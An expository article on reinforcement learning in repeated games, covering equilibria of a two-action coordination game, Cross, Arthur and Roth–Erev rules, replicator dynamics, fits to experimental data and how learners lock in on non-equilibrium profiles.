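# Reinforcement learning in repeated games: when experimentation lets players reach or leave an equilibrium

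## Repeated play, equilibria and what the learners can see

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies how players come to behave as they do when they face the same game repeatedly. Reinforcement is one of the simplest explanations. A player tries an action, receives a payoff, and becomes more likely to take that action again, by an amount that depends on the payoff. The player does not need a theory of how its opponents behave, or even to know that it has opponents.

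Chasparis (2025) notes in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* that researchers use such rules both to model human behaviour and to run engineering systems whose parts must optimise from their own measurements. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses wind farms as its running example. Each turbine slows the wind that reaches those behind it, so their output depends on how much energy it takes from the wind. Engineers lack an accurate formula for that dependence, but every turbine can measure its own power and adjust.

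A single learner in a fixed environment can use ordinary trial and error, but when several players learn at once, each player's payoffs change as the others learn. Young (2016) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". Methods that work for one learner may therefore fail for two, and even success needs a careful definition.

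### The stage game and its equilibria

The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. It has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every action profile, which is a list of one action per player. A player's strategy, written x, is its current probabilities over its own actions. A pure strategy puts probability 1 on a single action, and a mixed strategy spreads the probability over two or more.

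A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. A player may still have other strategies that do equally well. In a strict equilibrium, each player uses a pure strategy and would earn less by deviating alone.

One small game will serve as the example throughout. Two players each choose A or B, and both always receive the same payoff.

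| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 plays B | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The game comes from *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2011), which calls it the Typewriter Game, presumably after the choice between keyboard layouts. Both players want to match, and both would rather match on A. Since their interests don't conflict, any outcome other than (A,A) is due to the way they learn.

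At (A,A) each player earns 4, and a player who switches alone earns 2. At (B,B) each earns 3, and a player who switches alone again earns 2. Both profiles are therefore strict equilibria, although one is plainly worse than the other. At (A,B) each player earns 2, and either could do better alone: player 1 would earn 3 by moving to B, and player 2 would earn 4 by moving to A. So (A,B) is not an equilibrium, and by symmetry neither is (B,A). (If both players correct the mismatch in the same round, they swap places and earn 2 again.)

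There is also a mixed equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player randomises. Suppose player 2 plays A with probability q. Player 1 then expects

- 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q from playing A, and
- 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q from playing B.

The two are equal when q = 1/3, and each is then worth 8/3. The same calculation holds with the players exchanged, so when both play A with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing. A has the higher prize but gets the smaller probability because the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium have to leave the *other* player indifferent, and A must be rare enough to cancel its advantage. The players mismatch in 4/9 of all rounds, and each expects 8/3, which is less than either would get in either strict equilibrium. The balance is also fragile, because if player 2 becomes slightly more likely than 1/3 to play A, then A is the better choice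 for player 1.

### What a player can observe

An outsider with the payoff table can find these equilibria quickly. The players may have much less information, and what they know determines which learning rules they can use.

Suppose that in one round player 1 plays A, player 2 plays B, and both receive 2. If player 1 knows its own payoff table and sees player 2's action, it can work out that B would have given it 3. It can also keep a tally of player 2's past actions and choose the best reply to that record, a rule called fictitious play. If player 1 has no table and can't see player 2's action, it learns only that A yielded 2 in that round. To find out what B yields, it has to play B in a later round, and by then player 2 may be doing something different.

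Game theorists have names for these situations. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player uses its own payoff function and the record of everyone's past actions but not the payoff functions of the others. It is *completely uncoupled*, or payoff-based, if the player uses only its own past actions and the payoffs it received. A player of this second sort does not know its own payoff function in full, or even how many players there are, as *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) spells out. In symbols, following Shah and Marden, player i's strategy in round t has the form

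x_i(t) = F_i( a_i(1), u_i(1), …, a_i(t − 1), u_i(t − 1) ),

where a_i is the action that player i took in a round and u_i the payoff it got. No other player's action appears anywhere in the formula.

Reinforcement rules fit this form. A best-response rule, which estimates what every action would earn, played or not, and favours the best, normally needs more information. Young makes a related distinction, taken from Shoham, Powers and Grenager, between model-based learners, who predict their opponents' next actions and reply to the prediction, and model-free learners, who adjust to past experience without predicting anything. A player's information limits which rules it can use, but a player who sees everything may still learn by reinforcement. A player who sees only payoffs can also estimate what its other actions would earn if it spends some rounds trying them. Foster and Young (2006) built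 a rule on that principle in *Regret testing*. At random moments the player drops its usual strategy and picks an action uniformly at random. Later it compares the payoffs from those moments with its usual payoffs, and if some action did markedly better, it draws a new strategy at random. In any finite two-player game, with suitable settings, the players' behaviour is eventually close to an equilibrium with high probability at any given time.

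Payoff-based players, who observe only their own payoffs, cannot recognise an equilibrium when they are in one. Foster and Young note that their own learners may find an equilibrium and then leave it because they have no way of telling that they had reached it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, remark that any positive result for such players appears to require them to keep experimenting even at what seems to be an equilibrium. This is a remark rather than a theorem, but much of the theory of reinforcement in games depends on it.

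Shah and Marden illustrate this limit with two versions of a three-player game. Each player chooses A or B, and player 3 always plays B. Player 1 then gets 0 from A and 1/10 from B, whatever player 2 does. In the first version, player 2 earns 9/10 if player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, and that profile gives the highest total payoff. In the second, player 2 earns 0 from that profile, and the highest total with player 3 on B requires player 1 to play B. Player 1 observes the same payoffs from each action in both versions, so no completely uncoupled rule can lead player 1 to the efficient action in both.

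### Two things a player might learn

"Learning in a repeated game" can mean two things. A player may adjust its strategy for the stage game, keeping a set of probabilities x from round to round, choosing actions with those probabilities, and changing them slightly after each payoff. Or it may learn a plan that makes its current action depend on earlier play, such as "play A as long as the other player did so last time". Some authors, including Hart and Mas-Colell, use the word "strategy" only for such plans. Formally, a reinforcement rule is also such a plan, since past payoffs determine present probabilities. But the player does not choose the rule based on how the others will respond to it, and it learns only x.

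The difference matters because the repeated game has far more equilibria than the stage game. Young recalls the folk theorem, by which virtually every combination of payoffs can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets at least the amount it could guarantee itself. In the example game that amount is 8/3, which a player secures by playing A with probability 1/3. Players who are patient enough can therefore sustain any common payoff from 8/3 to 4. For instance, they could alternate between (A,A) and (A,B), averaging 3 a round, under the threat that if either deviates, both will play the 8/3 mixture forever. In half of the alternating rounds, they play a profile that is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

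Repeated games have so many equilibrium payoffs that reaching one shows little about a learning procedure. Young notes that many model-free procedures reach these payoffs, and that bringing the players' behaviour into equilibrium is much harder. Most of the theory studies this harder problem for the stage game, where players adjust x and the relevant equilibria are those of the one-round game.

### Reaching, getting stuck and leaving

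We can ask whether such a process reaches an equilibrium, whether it can get stuck somewhere else, and whether it can leave one equilibrium for another.

Players may not reach an equilibrium at all. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled process is sure to converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Randomness helps, and their 2006 paper gives a rule that leads play to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best reply to the others. Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random.

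In the example game, the players draw the four profiles with equal probability until (A,A) or (B,B) comes up twice in a row, and then they play that profile forever. So they always reach an equilibrium, but the two equilibria are equally likely, and half the time the players get 3 when they could have had 4. The rule also requires each player to see the other's actions and know its own payoff table, so payoff-based learners can't use it.

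Reinforcement learners are in more serious danger of getting stuck. Chasparis notes that it is hard to rule out their settling on a pure profile that is not an equilibrium, or on a mixed equilibrium. In the example game, the pure profiles that are not equilibria are the mismatches (A,B) and (B,A), and the mixed equilibrium is the 8/3 mixture. A player that has settled on A and receives 2 every time cannot tell from its payoffs that B would bring 3.

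Leaving an equilibrium raises a different problem. At (B,B), a player who tries A alone gets 2 instead of 3, so it learns to avoid the move that would help. The players see the payoff of 4 only if both happen to try A in the same round.

### What "in the long run" means

Answers to these questions depend on which long-run quantity one follows, and results that sound alike may concern different ones.

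The most demanding sense is convergence of strategies, in which each player's x approaches a fixed value, so its probabilities of choosing each action in the next round do too. If these probabilities approach (1, 0) for both players, the probability that the pair plays (A,A) approaches 1.

Convergence of average play requires only that the frequencies of past actions settle, as they do under fictitious play in zero-sum games. Each player's frequencies don't show how the players' actions line up. Suppose both players cycle through A, B, B in step. Each plays A a third of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but their actions always match and their average payoff is 10/3 a round. If one player's cycle is delayed by a round, the individual frequencies stay the same but the average payoff drops to 7/3. Independent mixing would give 8/3. Hart and Mas-Colell found the same problem in one of their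 own constructions, which got every player's frequencies right by making the players move in a synchronised cycle. They needed a more intricate rule to get the frequencies of whole action profiles right too.

Suppose that in every round each player has a small probability λ, the tremble rate, of ignoring its strategy and picking an action uniformly at random. Because the players never stop experimenting, the process never settles permanently in one state, so the natural measure is the fraction of a very long run that it spends near each state. A state is stochastically stable if that fraction stays above zero as λ shrinks towards zero. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) uses this approach to analyse reinforcement with trembles in games where every payoff is positive, as in the example.

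If a pair spends 90 per cent of its rounds at (A,A) and 10 per cent at (B,B), switching occasionally, its strategies never converge, but its average play converges to a 90–10 division that matches no Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If both shares remain positive in the limit as trembles become rare, both profiles are stochastically stable, since the definition requires only a positive share. A theorem that only pure equilibria are stochastically stable can therefore leave the players' earnings undetermined. Chasparis acknowledges this about his earlier result for coordination games, which shows that the long-run weight is on the pure equilibria but not how the players divide their time among them. In the example game, average earnings could be anywhere from 3 to 4 a round, depending on that division.

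## How reinforcing played actions moves a strategy

A player who learns by reinforcement revises its strategy x after every round. The simplest revision uses the action a that the player took, the payoff u that it received, and a small positive number ε, the step size:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + ε · u · (e_a − x(t)).

Here e_a is the strategy that plays a with certainty. The bracket is the gap between e_a and the current strategy, and the player closes a fraction εu of it.

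In the example game, player 1 starts at 50/50 and ε = 0.1. If both players choose A, each earns 4. Player 1 then closes a fraction 0.4 of the gap between A's probability and 1. The gap is 0.5, so the probability of A rises by 0.2 to 0.7. If player 2 had chosen B instead, player 1 would have earned 2 and the probability of A would have risen to 0.6, even though B would have earned player 1 more (3). Player 2, who also earned 2 but played B, would have lowered its own probability of A from 0.5 to 0.4, so the two strategies would have moved apart. As long as payoffs are positive, the action just played always becomes more likely, and a lower payoff only makes the increase smaller. An action becomes less likely only when the player uses a different one.

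Steps get smaller as a strategy approaches certainty. When the probability of A is 0.9, a payoff of 4 raises it only to 0.94. If both players start at 50/50 and happen to play A ten times in a row, each player's probability of B is multiplied by 0.6 each time and ends at about 0.003.

The formula can also be written as x(t + 1) = (1 − εu) · x(t) + εu · e_a. The strategy is therefore a weighted average of its starting value and the player's past actions, with more weight on actions that earned higher payoffs and less on older ones. Chasparis considers this averaging an advantage when payoffs are noisy, because a single bad measurement has only a limited effect on the strategy. The formula works only if εu lies between 0 and 1. For example, with ε = 0.1, a payoff of −4 would change an action's probability from 0.1 to −0.26.

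### Cross, Arthur, Roth and Erev

Several well-known rules share this form but differ in the size of the step. In Cross's rule, ε equals 1 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the player closes a fraction of the gap equal to the payoff. Dividing every payoff in the example game by ten and applying Cross's rule gives the same steps as above. The rule descends from a model that Bush and Mosteller developed in psychology in the 1950s. Other versions of that model compare each payoff with an aspiration level.

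Engineers arrived at much the same formula through learning automata, simple devices that adjust a set of probabilities in response to feedback. In the linear reward-inaction scheme, the feedback is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success moves the strategy a fraction ε of the way towards always playing the action just taken, and a failure leaves it unchanged. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) classes Cross's rule as a learning automaton.

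Roth and Erev's rule changes the player's strategy less directly, through a positive number for each action called its propensity. The player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the action played. Hopkins and Posch (2003) point out in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that statisticians proposed an identical scheme for clinical trials. An urn holds a different colour of ball for each treatment. The doctor draws a ball, puts it back, and gives the patient the matching treatment. If the treatment succeeds, the doctor adds another ball of the same colour.

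If Q is the sum of the propensities before the round, this becomes the basic formula with a step size of 1/(Q + u). Q includes every payoff the player has earned, so the steps shrink with experience. If a player with propensities of 5 and 5 plays A and earns 4, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 9/14, or about 0.64. After a hundred rounds with an average payoff of 3, Q is 310, and the same payoff of 4 would move a player at 50/50 only to 0.506.

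Arthur's rule begins with the same propensities, but after every round the player rescales them so that their sum follows a fixed schedule, Ct in round t, for some constant C. The step size becomes 1/(Ct + u). It still shrinks roughly like 1/t, but the timetable no longer depends on how much the player has earned. (Chasparis gives a version with t raised to a power between 0 and 1, in which steps shrink more slowly.)

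| Rule | Fraction of the gap closed after payoff u | Weight of new payoffs over time | Payoffs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | εu | constant | positive, with εu below 1 |
| Cross | u | constant | between 0 and 1 |
| Linear reward-inaction | ε after a success, 0 after a failure | constant | 0 or 1 |
| Arthur | u/(Ct + u) | falls on a fixed schedule | positive |
| Roth–Erev | u/(Q + u) | falls as earnings accumulate | positive |

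With constant steps, old experience fades and recent payoffs always count, whereas with shrinking steps the past keeps its weight and each new round counts for less. Steps can also shrink at first and then level off. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, consider a variant with forgetting, in which every propensity loses 0.1 per cent of its value after each round. The sum of the propensities grows until the amount forgotten each round equals the average payoff, which happens when the sum is about 1,000 times that payoff. From then on, the steps stay roughly constant.

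The propensity rules need positive payoffs because a negative propensity would make the choice probabilities meaningless. A common remedy is to subtract the lowest possible payoff from every payoff. This does not change the equilibria of the stage game, but it does change the learning. In the example game, payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 become 2, 1 and 0. Mismatches then leave both strategies as they were, and a match on A reinforces twice as strongly as a match on B.

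### How well the rule describes people

Roth and Erev chose their rule to fit two regularities from the psychology of learning: people tend to repeat what has worked, and learning curves start steep and then flatten. In general, Cross's rule reproduces only the first. Roth and Erev then compared their rule with experiments on three games, which subjects had played ten times each against changing opponents.

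- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other accepts, or rejects and leaves both with nothing.
- In the market game, usually nine buyers bid for one object, and the seller accepts or rejects the highest bid.
- In the best-shot game, two players contribute to a public good one after the other, and only the larger contribution counts.

In all three games, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out, gives one player most or all of the gains. The subjects approached it in two of the games. In the market game, the share of bids at the highest feasible prices by round ten ranged from almost 40 to over 70 per cent across the four countries. In the best-shot game, the first movers learned to contribute nothing. But in the ultimatum game, the most common demand at the start was half the money in every country.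 After ten rounds it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 60 per cent in Israel, and the most common demands in Japan were 55 and 60 per cent.

Roth and Erev simulated simplified versions of the games, with starting propensities estimated from the subjects' first two rounds. Simulated behavior differed between the games in the same way as the subjects' behavior. In the best-shot game, when both players knew all the payoffs, simulated first movers contributed nothing with a probability of about 0.8 by round ten. When they knew only their own payoffs, the probability was a little over 0.5. The real subjects also learned more slowly when they knew only their own payoffs. When they knew all the payoffs, they learned faster than the simulated players, and every first mover had learned to contribute nothing before round ten. In the ultimatum game, the simulated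 demands stayed well short of the equilibrium, and the differences between countries grew much as they did among the real subjects.

The rule gives a simple explanation of the ultimatum result. A responder who accepts 1 out of 10 adds 1 to the propensity to accept, while one who refuses adds 0 to the propensity to refuse, so responders learn to accept small offers only slowly. A proposer whose demand of 5 is accepted adds 5 to the propensity to demand 5, while a refused demand of 9 adds nothing. Proposers can therefore learn to make moderate demands before responders learn to accept small offers.

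We can learn little from ten rounds of data about where such learning ends. Roth and Erev ran three variants of their rule on the ultimatum game, from random starting points, for up to a million rounds. The first dropped any action whose probability fell below 0.01. The second diverted 5 per cent of each payoff to neighbouring actions, so that players kept experimenting to some extent, and the third added forgetting to the second. The three behaved similarly for about the first 10,000 rounds. By the end, players using the third variant had reached the equilibrium demand in all five runs, and those using the other two had not. Roth and Erev concluded that a model's intermediate-term predictions may be more useful than its limit, at least for predicting what people do.

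Erev and Roth (1998) set a harder test with longer experiments. In *Predicting How People Play Games*, they collected every experiment they could find with at least a hundred rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added one of their own. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in a paper with the same title, describe the twelve games and compare the models' scores. Five games follow a design by Suppes and Atkinson, in which each player has two actions and the chosen pair sets each player's chance of winning. The other seven include win-or-lose games with four or five actions and three games by Ochs that differ in the size of one prize.

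To score a model, they divided each experiment into blocks of rounds and compared the observed frequency of an action in each block with the model's frequency. The score is the mean squared difference multiplied by 100, so a lower score means a closer fit. A score of 1 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. The overall scores below are theirs, and the last two columns average their game-by-game figures.

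| Model | All 12 games | Five Suppes–Atkinson games | Other seven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3.57 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| Roth–Erev, one parameter | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.50 |
| Roth–Erev, three parameters | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Fictitious play, four parameters | 0.71 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Sarin–Vahid, one parameter | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.16 |

The simplest Roth–Erev model has one parameter, the strength of the initial propensities, which are equal for all actions. When that parameter was estimated from eleven games and used to predict the twelfth, the model's average score was 1.02, almost as good as the 1.00 it achieved when fitted to all twelve, so the result does not come from overfitting.

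The one-parameter model's lead over equilibrium in the overall average comes entirely from the five Suppes–Atkinson games, four of which Suppes and Atkinson ran without monetary payoffs. In the other seven games, equilibrium predicts better on average. In O'Neill's four-action game, equilibrium scored 0.14 and the one-parameter model 1.81. The three-parameter version, which adds forgetting and experimentation, beats equilibrium on both groups of games.

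The data also do not show that people choose at random in proportion to past rewards. In Sarin and Vahid's model, a player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and always takes the action with the highest estimate. This model fits slightly better overall than the one-parameter Roth–Erev model and predicts about equally well, with a score of 1.01. Camerer and Ho's *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999) favours a hybrid in which players also reinforce actions they did not take, according to what those actions would have earned. Reinforcing only played actions is a good first approximation to human learning, but richer models usually improve on it.

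### The average motion

A reinforcement learner's strategy changes randomly because its actions are random, but we can calculate the average change from one round to the next. Suppose a player has two actions, A and B, and plays A with probability x. Given the other players' strategies, A earns u_A on average and B earns u_B.

- With probability x the player takes A, and x rises by ε · u_A · (1 − x) on average.
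- With probability 1 − x it takes B, and x falls by ε · u_B · x on average.

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them gives an expected change of

ε · x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B).

If the steps are small, many rounds pass before x changes much, and the random parts largely cancel. Measuring time as ε times the number of rounds then gives a differential equation, the mean dynamics:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B).

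The better action gains probability at a speed proportional to its advantage. The factor x(1 − x) slows the motion near certainty, where the player hardly ever takes one of the two actions and so hardly ever learns from it. With more than two actions, the probability x_j of action j follows

dx_j/dt = x_j · (u_j − ū),

where u_j is the expected payoff from j and ū is the average payoff under the current strategy.

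This is the replicator equation from biology, where x_j is the share of a population that belongs to type j, and a type spreads when it reproduces faster than average. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that a version of Bush and Mosteller's model converges to this equation in a continuous-time limit. One player's probabilities therefore behave like the shares of competing types in a population. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes how researchers later extended the connection to other learning methods, including Q-learning, in which a player keeps a running estimate of each action's value.

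In the example game, let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose A. Player 1's payoff difference is (2 + 2y) − (3 − y) = 3y − 1, and the game is symmetric, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 1).

If both players start at 50/50, both probabilities rise and the solution goes to (A,A). If both start below 1/3, it goes to (B,B).

Adding a constant to every payoff leaves these equations unchanged, since they depend only on payoff differences. But the individual steps become larger as payoffs rise, so two versions of a game can have identical mean dynamics and quite different amounts of randomness around them.

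The Roth–Erev rule also leads to the replicator equation, but with each player's motion multiplied by a factor of its own, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) note in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*. Hopkins and Posch trace this factor to the step size, which is about 1/Q. A player who earns more accumulates propensities faster, so its steps shrink sooner. This gives the adjusted replicator equation, in which each player's rate of change is divided by its average payoff. In the example game, the players always earn the same amount, so their steps shrink together if their initial propensities have the same sum.

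### How far the approximation reaches

With ε = 0.1 and both players at 50/50, the expected change in x is 0.0125 a round, but the actual change is +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 or −0.15, depending on the profile. Over a few dozen rounds, chance outweighs the average change. Smaller steps reduce the effect of chance because the random changes partly cancel, while the average changes add up. Over T units of time, which take T/ε rounds, the total average change does not depend on ε, and the accumulated noise is of the order of √(εT). Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces that noise tenfold but requires a hundred times as many rounds.

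*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the theorem that Cross's rule follows the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time as the step size ε goes to zero. One fixes the length of time first, then chooses ε small enough to keep the learner close to the equation's solution over that time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee where a learner ends up if it plays forever with the same ε.

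Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* shows that, for learners whose steps shrink, the approximation error stays small over any length of time if the replicator solution converges fast enough. Solutions that start close to a strict equilibrium always converge that fast. The result does not establish where a learner ends up if it starts elsewhere.

Hopkins and Posch give a simple game in which the equation is misleading. Each of two players chooses U or D. A player gets 2 from U and 1 from D, whatever the other player does, so the equation for the probability x of playing U is dx/dt = x(1 − x). From any starting point with 0 < x < 1, the solution goes to U. Under Arthur's rule with C below 1, however, the strategies converge with positive probability to a profile in which at least one player uses D. Under the Roth–Erev rule that probability is zero. Both rules have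 mean dynamics of the replicator type, with the same rest points and the same local stability, and steps that shrink roughly like 1/t.

Away from the edges of the strategy space, random fluctuations keep pushing a learner off an unstable point, and a standard theorem uses this to show that the process cannot converge there. The theorem does not apply when a strategy approaches playing one action with certainty, because the fluctuations die away along with the average motion. Hopkins and Posch found that several earlier proofs had relied on the theorem in this case. Using a different argument, they confirmed that the earlier conclusions were essentially right for the Roth–Erev rule.

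Step size alone can also change the outcome. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three round-by-round processes from biology, economics and online learning. All three reduce to the replicator equation when steps are tiny. In a congestion game with two actions, the biological process always converges to equilibrium. With large steps, the economic process may converge, cycle or become chaotic, and the online-learning process becomes fully chaotic.

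### Where the average motion stops

A rest point is a combination of strategies that the mean dynamics leave unchanged. In the replicator equation, this requires x_j · (u_j − ū) = 0 for every action of every player, so each action must either have probability zero or earn the player's average payoff.

Every pure profile meets this condition, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Each player uses only one action, so that action earns the average, and all the others have probability zero. The condition does not require the unused actions to be worse.

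At an interior rest point, where every action has positive probability, all of a player's actions must earn the same payoff. No change of strategy can then raise the player's payoff, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a rest point, because a player in equilibrium gives positive probability only to actions that do equally well.

The example game has five rest points:

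| Rest point | Probabilities of A | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 1 and 1 | yes, strict |
| (B,B) | 0 and 0 | yes, strict |
| (A,B) | 1 and 0 | no |
| (B,A) | 0 and 1 | no |
| Mixed | 1/3 and 1/3 | yes |

The two mismatches are on the list because a player never takes an action that has probability zero, so that action is never reinforced, even if it would give a higher payoff. The basic formula gives the same result, because when x equals e_a, the gap is zero and the strategy does not change, whatever the payoff.

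The mean dynamics lead away from a mismatch if the players give their other actions even a small probability. Near (A,B), player 1's small probability of playing B grows at a rate of about 1 per unit of time, and player 2's small probability of playing A grows at a rate of about 2. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that if a solution of the replicator equation starts with every probability positive and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Strict equilibria attract all solutions that start close enough. According to the equation alone, players who start with some probability on every action should not settle at a rest point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. But an actual learner takes random steps of finite size and may get stuck at one.

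One of Roth and Erev's ultimatum simulations ended this way. It used the variant that drops any action once its probability falls below 0.01. After 3,988 rounds, the proposer was certain to demand 6 out of 10, although the responder would very probably have accepted a demand for 8. The proposer had already dropped the higher demands, so it could not discover that they would now succeed.

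## How learners lock in on profiles that are not equilibria

In the example game, suppose player 1 almost always plays B and player 2 almost always plays A. The mean dynamics lead away from this mismatch, but each time player 1 plays B, player 1 becomes less likely to try A. If the players never tremble, their other actions can become rare so quickly that the players lock in, meaning that from some round on they play the same action profile forever.

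### When an unbroken run can last forever

Suppose the players have repeated a profile for k rounds so far, and let y_i(k) be the probability that player i does something else in the next round. The players draw their actions independently, so they repeat the profile once more with probability (1 − y_1(k))(1 − y_2(k)). The probability that they never leave it is the product of these terms over all future rounds:

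(1 − y_1(0))(1 − y_2(0)) · (1 − y_1(1))(1 − y_2(1)) · (1 − y_1(2))(1 − y_2(2)) · …

Every factor is below 1 and there are infinitely many of them, so the product may be zero. If one player's values of y are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that this player is still repeating its action after n rounds is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · …, which equals 1/(n + 1) and goes to zero. If the values are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never falls below 1/2. The other actions become rarer in both cases, but only the second sequence shrinks fast enough to keep the product above zero.

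The product is positive if, for every player, the y_i(k) have a finite sum over time and none of them equals 1. If the sum is infinite for any player, the product is zero. This is because −log(1 − y) is close to y when y is small, so the logarithm of the product stays finite exactly when the sums do.

This sum does not depend on what the unplayed actions would have earned, so a profile can pass the test whether or not it is an equilibrium.

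### Constant steps: lock-in is certain

With a constant step size ε, each repetition of a profile multiplies y_i, the probability that player i chooses a different action, by 1 − εu_i, where u_i is player i's payoff from the profile. If the players keep repeating the profile, y_i shrinks geometrically, and its sum over all repetitions is y_i(0)/(εu_i). This sum is finite whenever u_i is positive, so if all payoffs are positive, players can lock in on any profile that they play with positive probability.

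Chasparis also proved that, without trembles, such players are certain to lock in on some profile eventually. Once they have played a profile, each player i repeats its action with probability at least εu_i, so the chance that they never leave has a positive minimum, whatever happened before. If that minimum is p, the chance that they change profile n more times is at most (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

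Take the example game with both players at 50/50 and ε = 0.1. If they draw (B,A), each earns 2, and each player's probability of doing something else falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.32, then to 0.256. The chance that they draw (B,A) in the first round and never leave it is the product of (1 − 0.5 · 0.8^k)² over k = 0, 1, 2, …, which is 0.26 per cent. With ε = 0.2 the probabilities shrink by a factor of 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the chance rises to 4.7 per cent. The same calculation for each profile gives:

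| Profile drawn first and never left | Payoff to each | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 4 | 4.7% | 19.3% |
| (B,B) | 3 | 1.8% | 12.2% |
| (A,B) | 2 | 0.26% | 4.7% |
| (B,A) | 2 | 0.26% | 4.7% |
| Any of the four | | 7% | 41% |

These figures understate the chance of ending at a mismatch. Counting both mismatches doubles the figure for (B,A). More importantly, at ε = 0.1 only 7 per cent of pairs stay with their first profile forever, and the other 93 per cent must also lock in on some profile eventually. Some of them will by chance come close to playing a mismatch consistently, and they are then much more likely to lock in on it. If player 1 plays B with probability 0.9 and player 2 plays A with probability 0.9, the chance that they always play (B,A) from then on is 36 per cent. Calculating the total chance would require adding up the probabilities of every route by which a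 pair can arrive at a mismatch.

Smaller steps make this kind of lock-in rarer. At ε = 0.01, the chance of drawing (B,A) first and never leaving it is about 5 in 10^26. Similarly, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) report in *Reinforcement Learning* that a single learner using linear reward-inaction always ends up choosing one action with certainty. Sometimes it is the wrong action, but a small enough step makes that outcome as unlikely as one wants.

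The protection is weaker for a learner that starts with a strong bias towards the worse option. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) proved that a reward-inaction learner with two options ends up on the worse one with probability at least (1 − x)^(1/(pε)), where x is the starting probability of the better option and p is the worse option's success rate. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about one in a million for a learner that starts at 50/50, but 82 per cent for one that starts with a 1 per cent chance of choosing the better option. Cutting ε to 0.01 still leaves the second bound at 13 per cent.

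### A state that the players approach but never enter

A pure profile is an absorbing state, meaning that players cannot leave it once they are in it. But players who start at 50/50 never reach it exactly. After k rounds of (B,A) at ε = 0.1, player 1 plays A with probability 0.5 · 0.8^k, which is positive for every k. Lamberton and colleagues likewise state that the two endpoints are absorbing for their learner, and that a learner that starts between them stays between them in every round.

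Lock-in concerns the players' actions, and these can stop changing at a finite time even though the strategies keep moving. After 20 rounds of (B,A), there is still a chance of about 5.6 per cent that at least one player will ever do something else. After 50 rounds, it is about 1 in 14,000. The pure profile is absorbing in the sense that the chance of ever leaving goes to zero as the strategies approach it. An observer can become more and more confident that the players have locked in, but no finite record proves it. (Trembles at a fixed rate change this completely, because they keep y above a fixed minimum and make the sum infinite.)

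### Steps that shrink like 1/k

Taking smaller and smaller steps might keep a learner from freezing. Chasparis and colleagues considered steps of 1/(k^ν + 1) in round k, with ν above 1/2 and at most 1. When ν = 1, each repetition of a profile that pays u multiplies y by 1 − u/(k + 1), so y falls like k^(−u) over many rounds. The sum of k^(−u) over all rounds is finite only if u is greater than 1.

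Suppose the players reach round 10 at 50/50 and then repeat a profile. The example starts at round 10 because the steps in the first few rounds are so large that a payoff of 2 would raise a strategy's probability straight to 1. If the profile pays 2, y equals 45/(k(k − 1)) in round k, and its sum from round 10 on is 5, so the players can repeat the profile forever. If the profile pays 1, y equals 5/k and the sum is infinite, so they cannot.

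In general, if every payoff in the game exceeds 1, the players repeat the same profile forever with a probability that is bounded away from zero over all starting points. Chasparis and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of the example game, using ν = 0.78, in which the players settle on a mismatch. When ν is below 1, the steps shrink more slowly and the probabilities of the other actions fall faster than any power of k, so any positive payoff is enough for the players to lock in.

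Lamberton and colleagues found exactly when a single learner can lock in on the worse option. With steps of C/(k + C), the learner has a positive chance of doing so if C times that option's success rate exceeds 1, and no chance otherwise. C = 1 is therefore always safe in their setting, where payoffs are 0 or 1. But *How fast is the bandit?*, a follow-up on the same rule, shows that a larger C makes the learner converge faster, up to the point at which it can fail.

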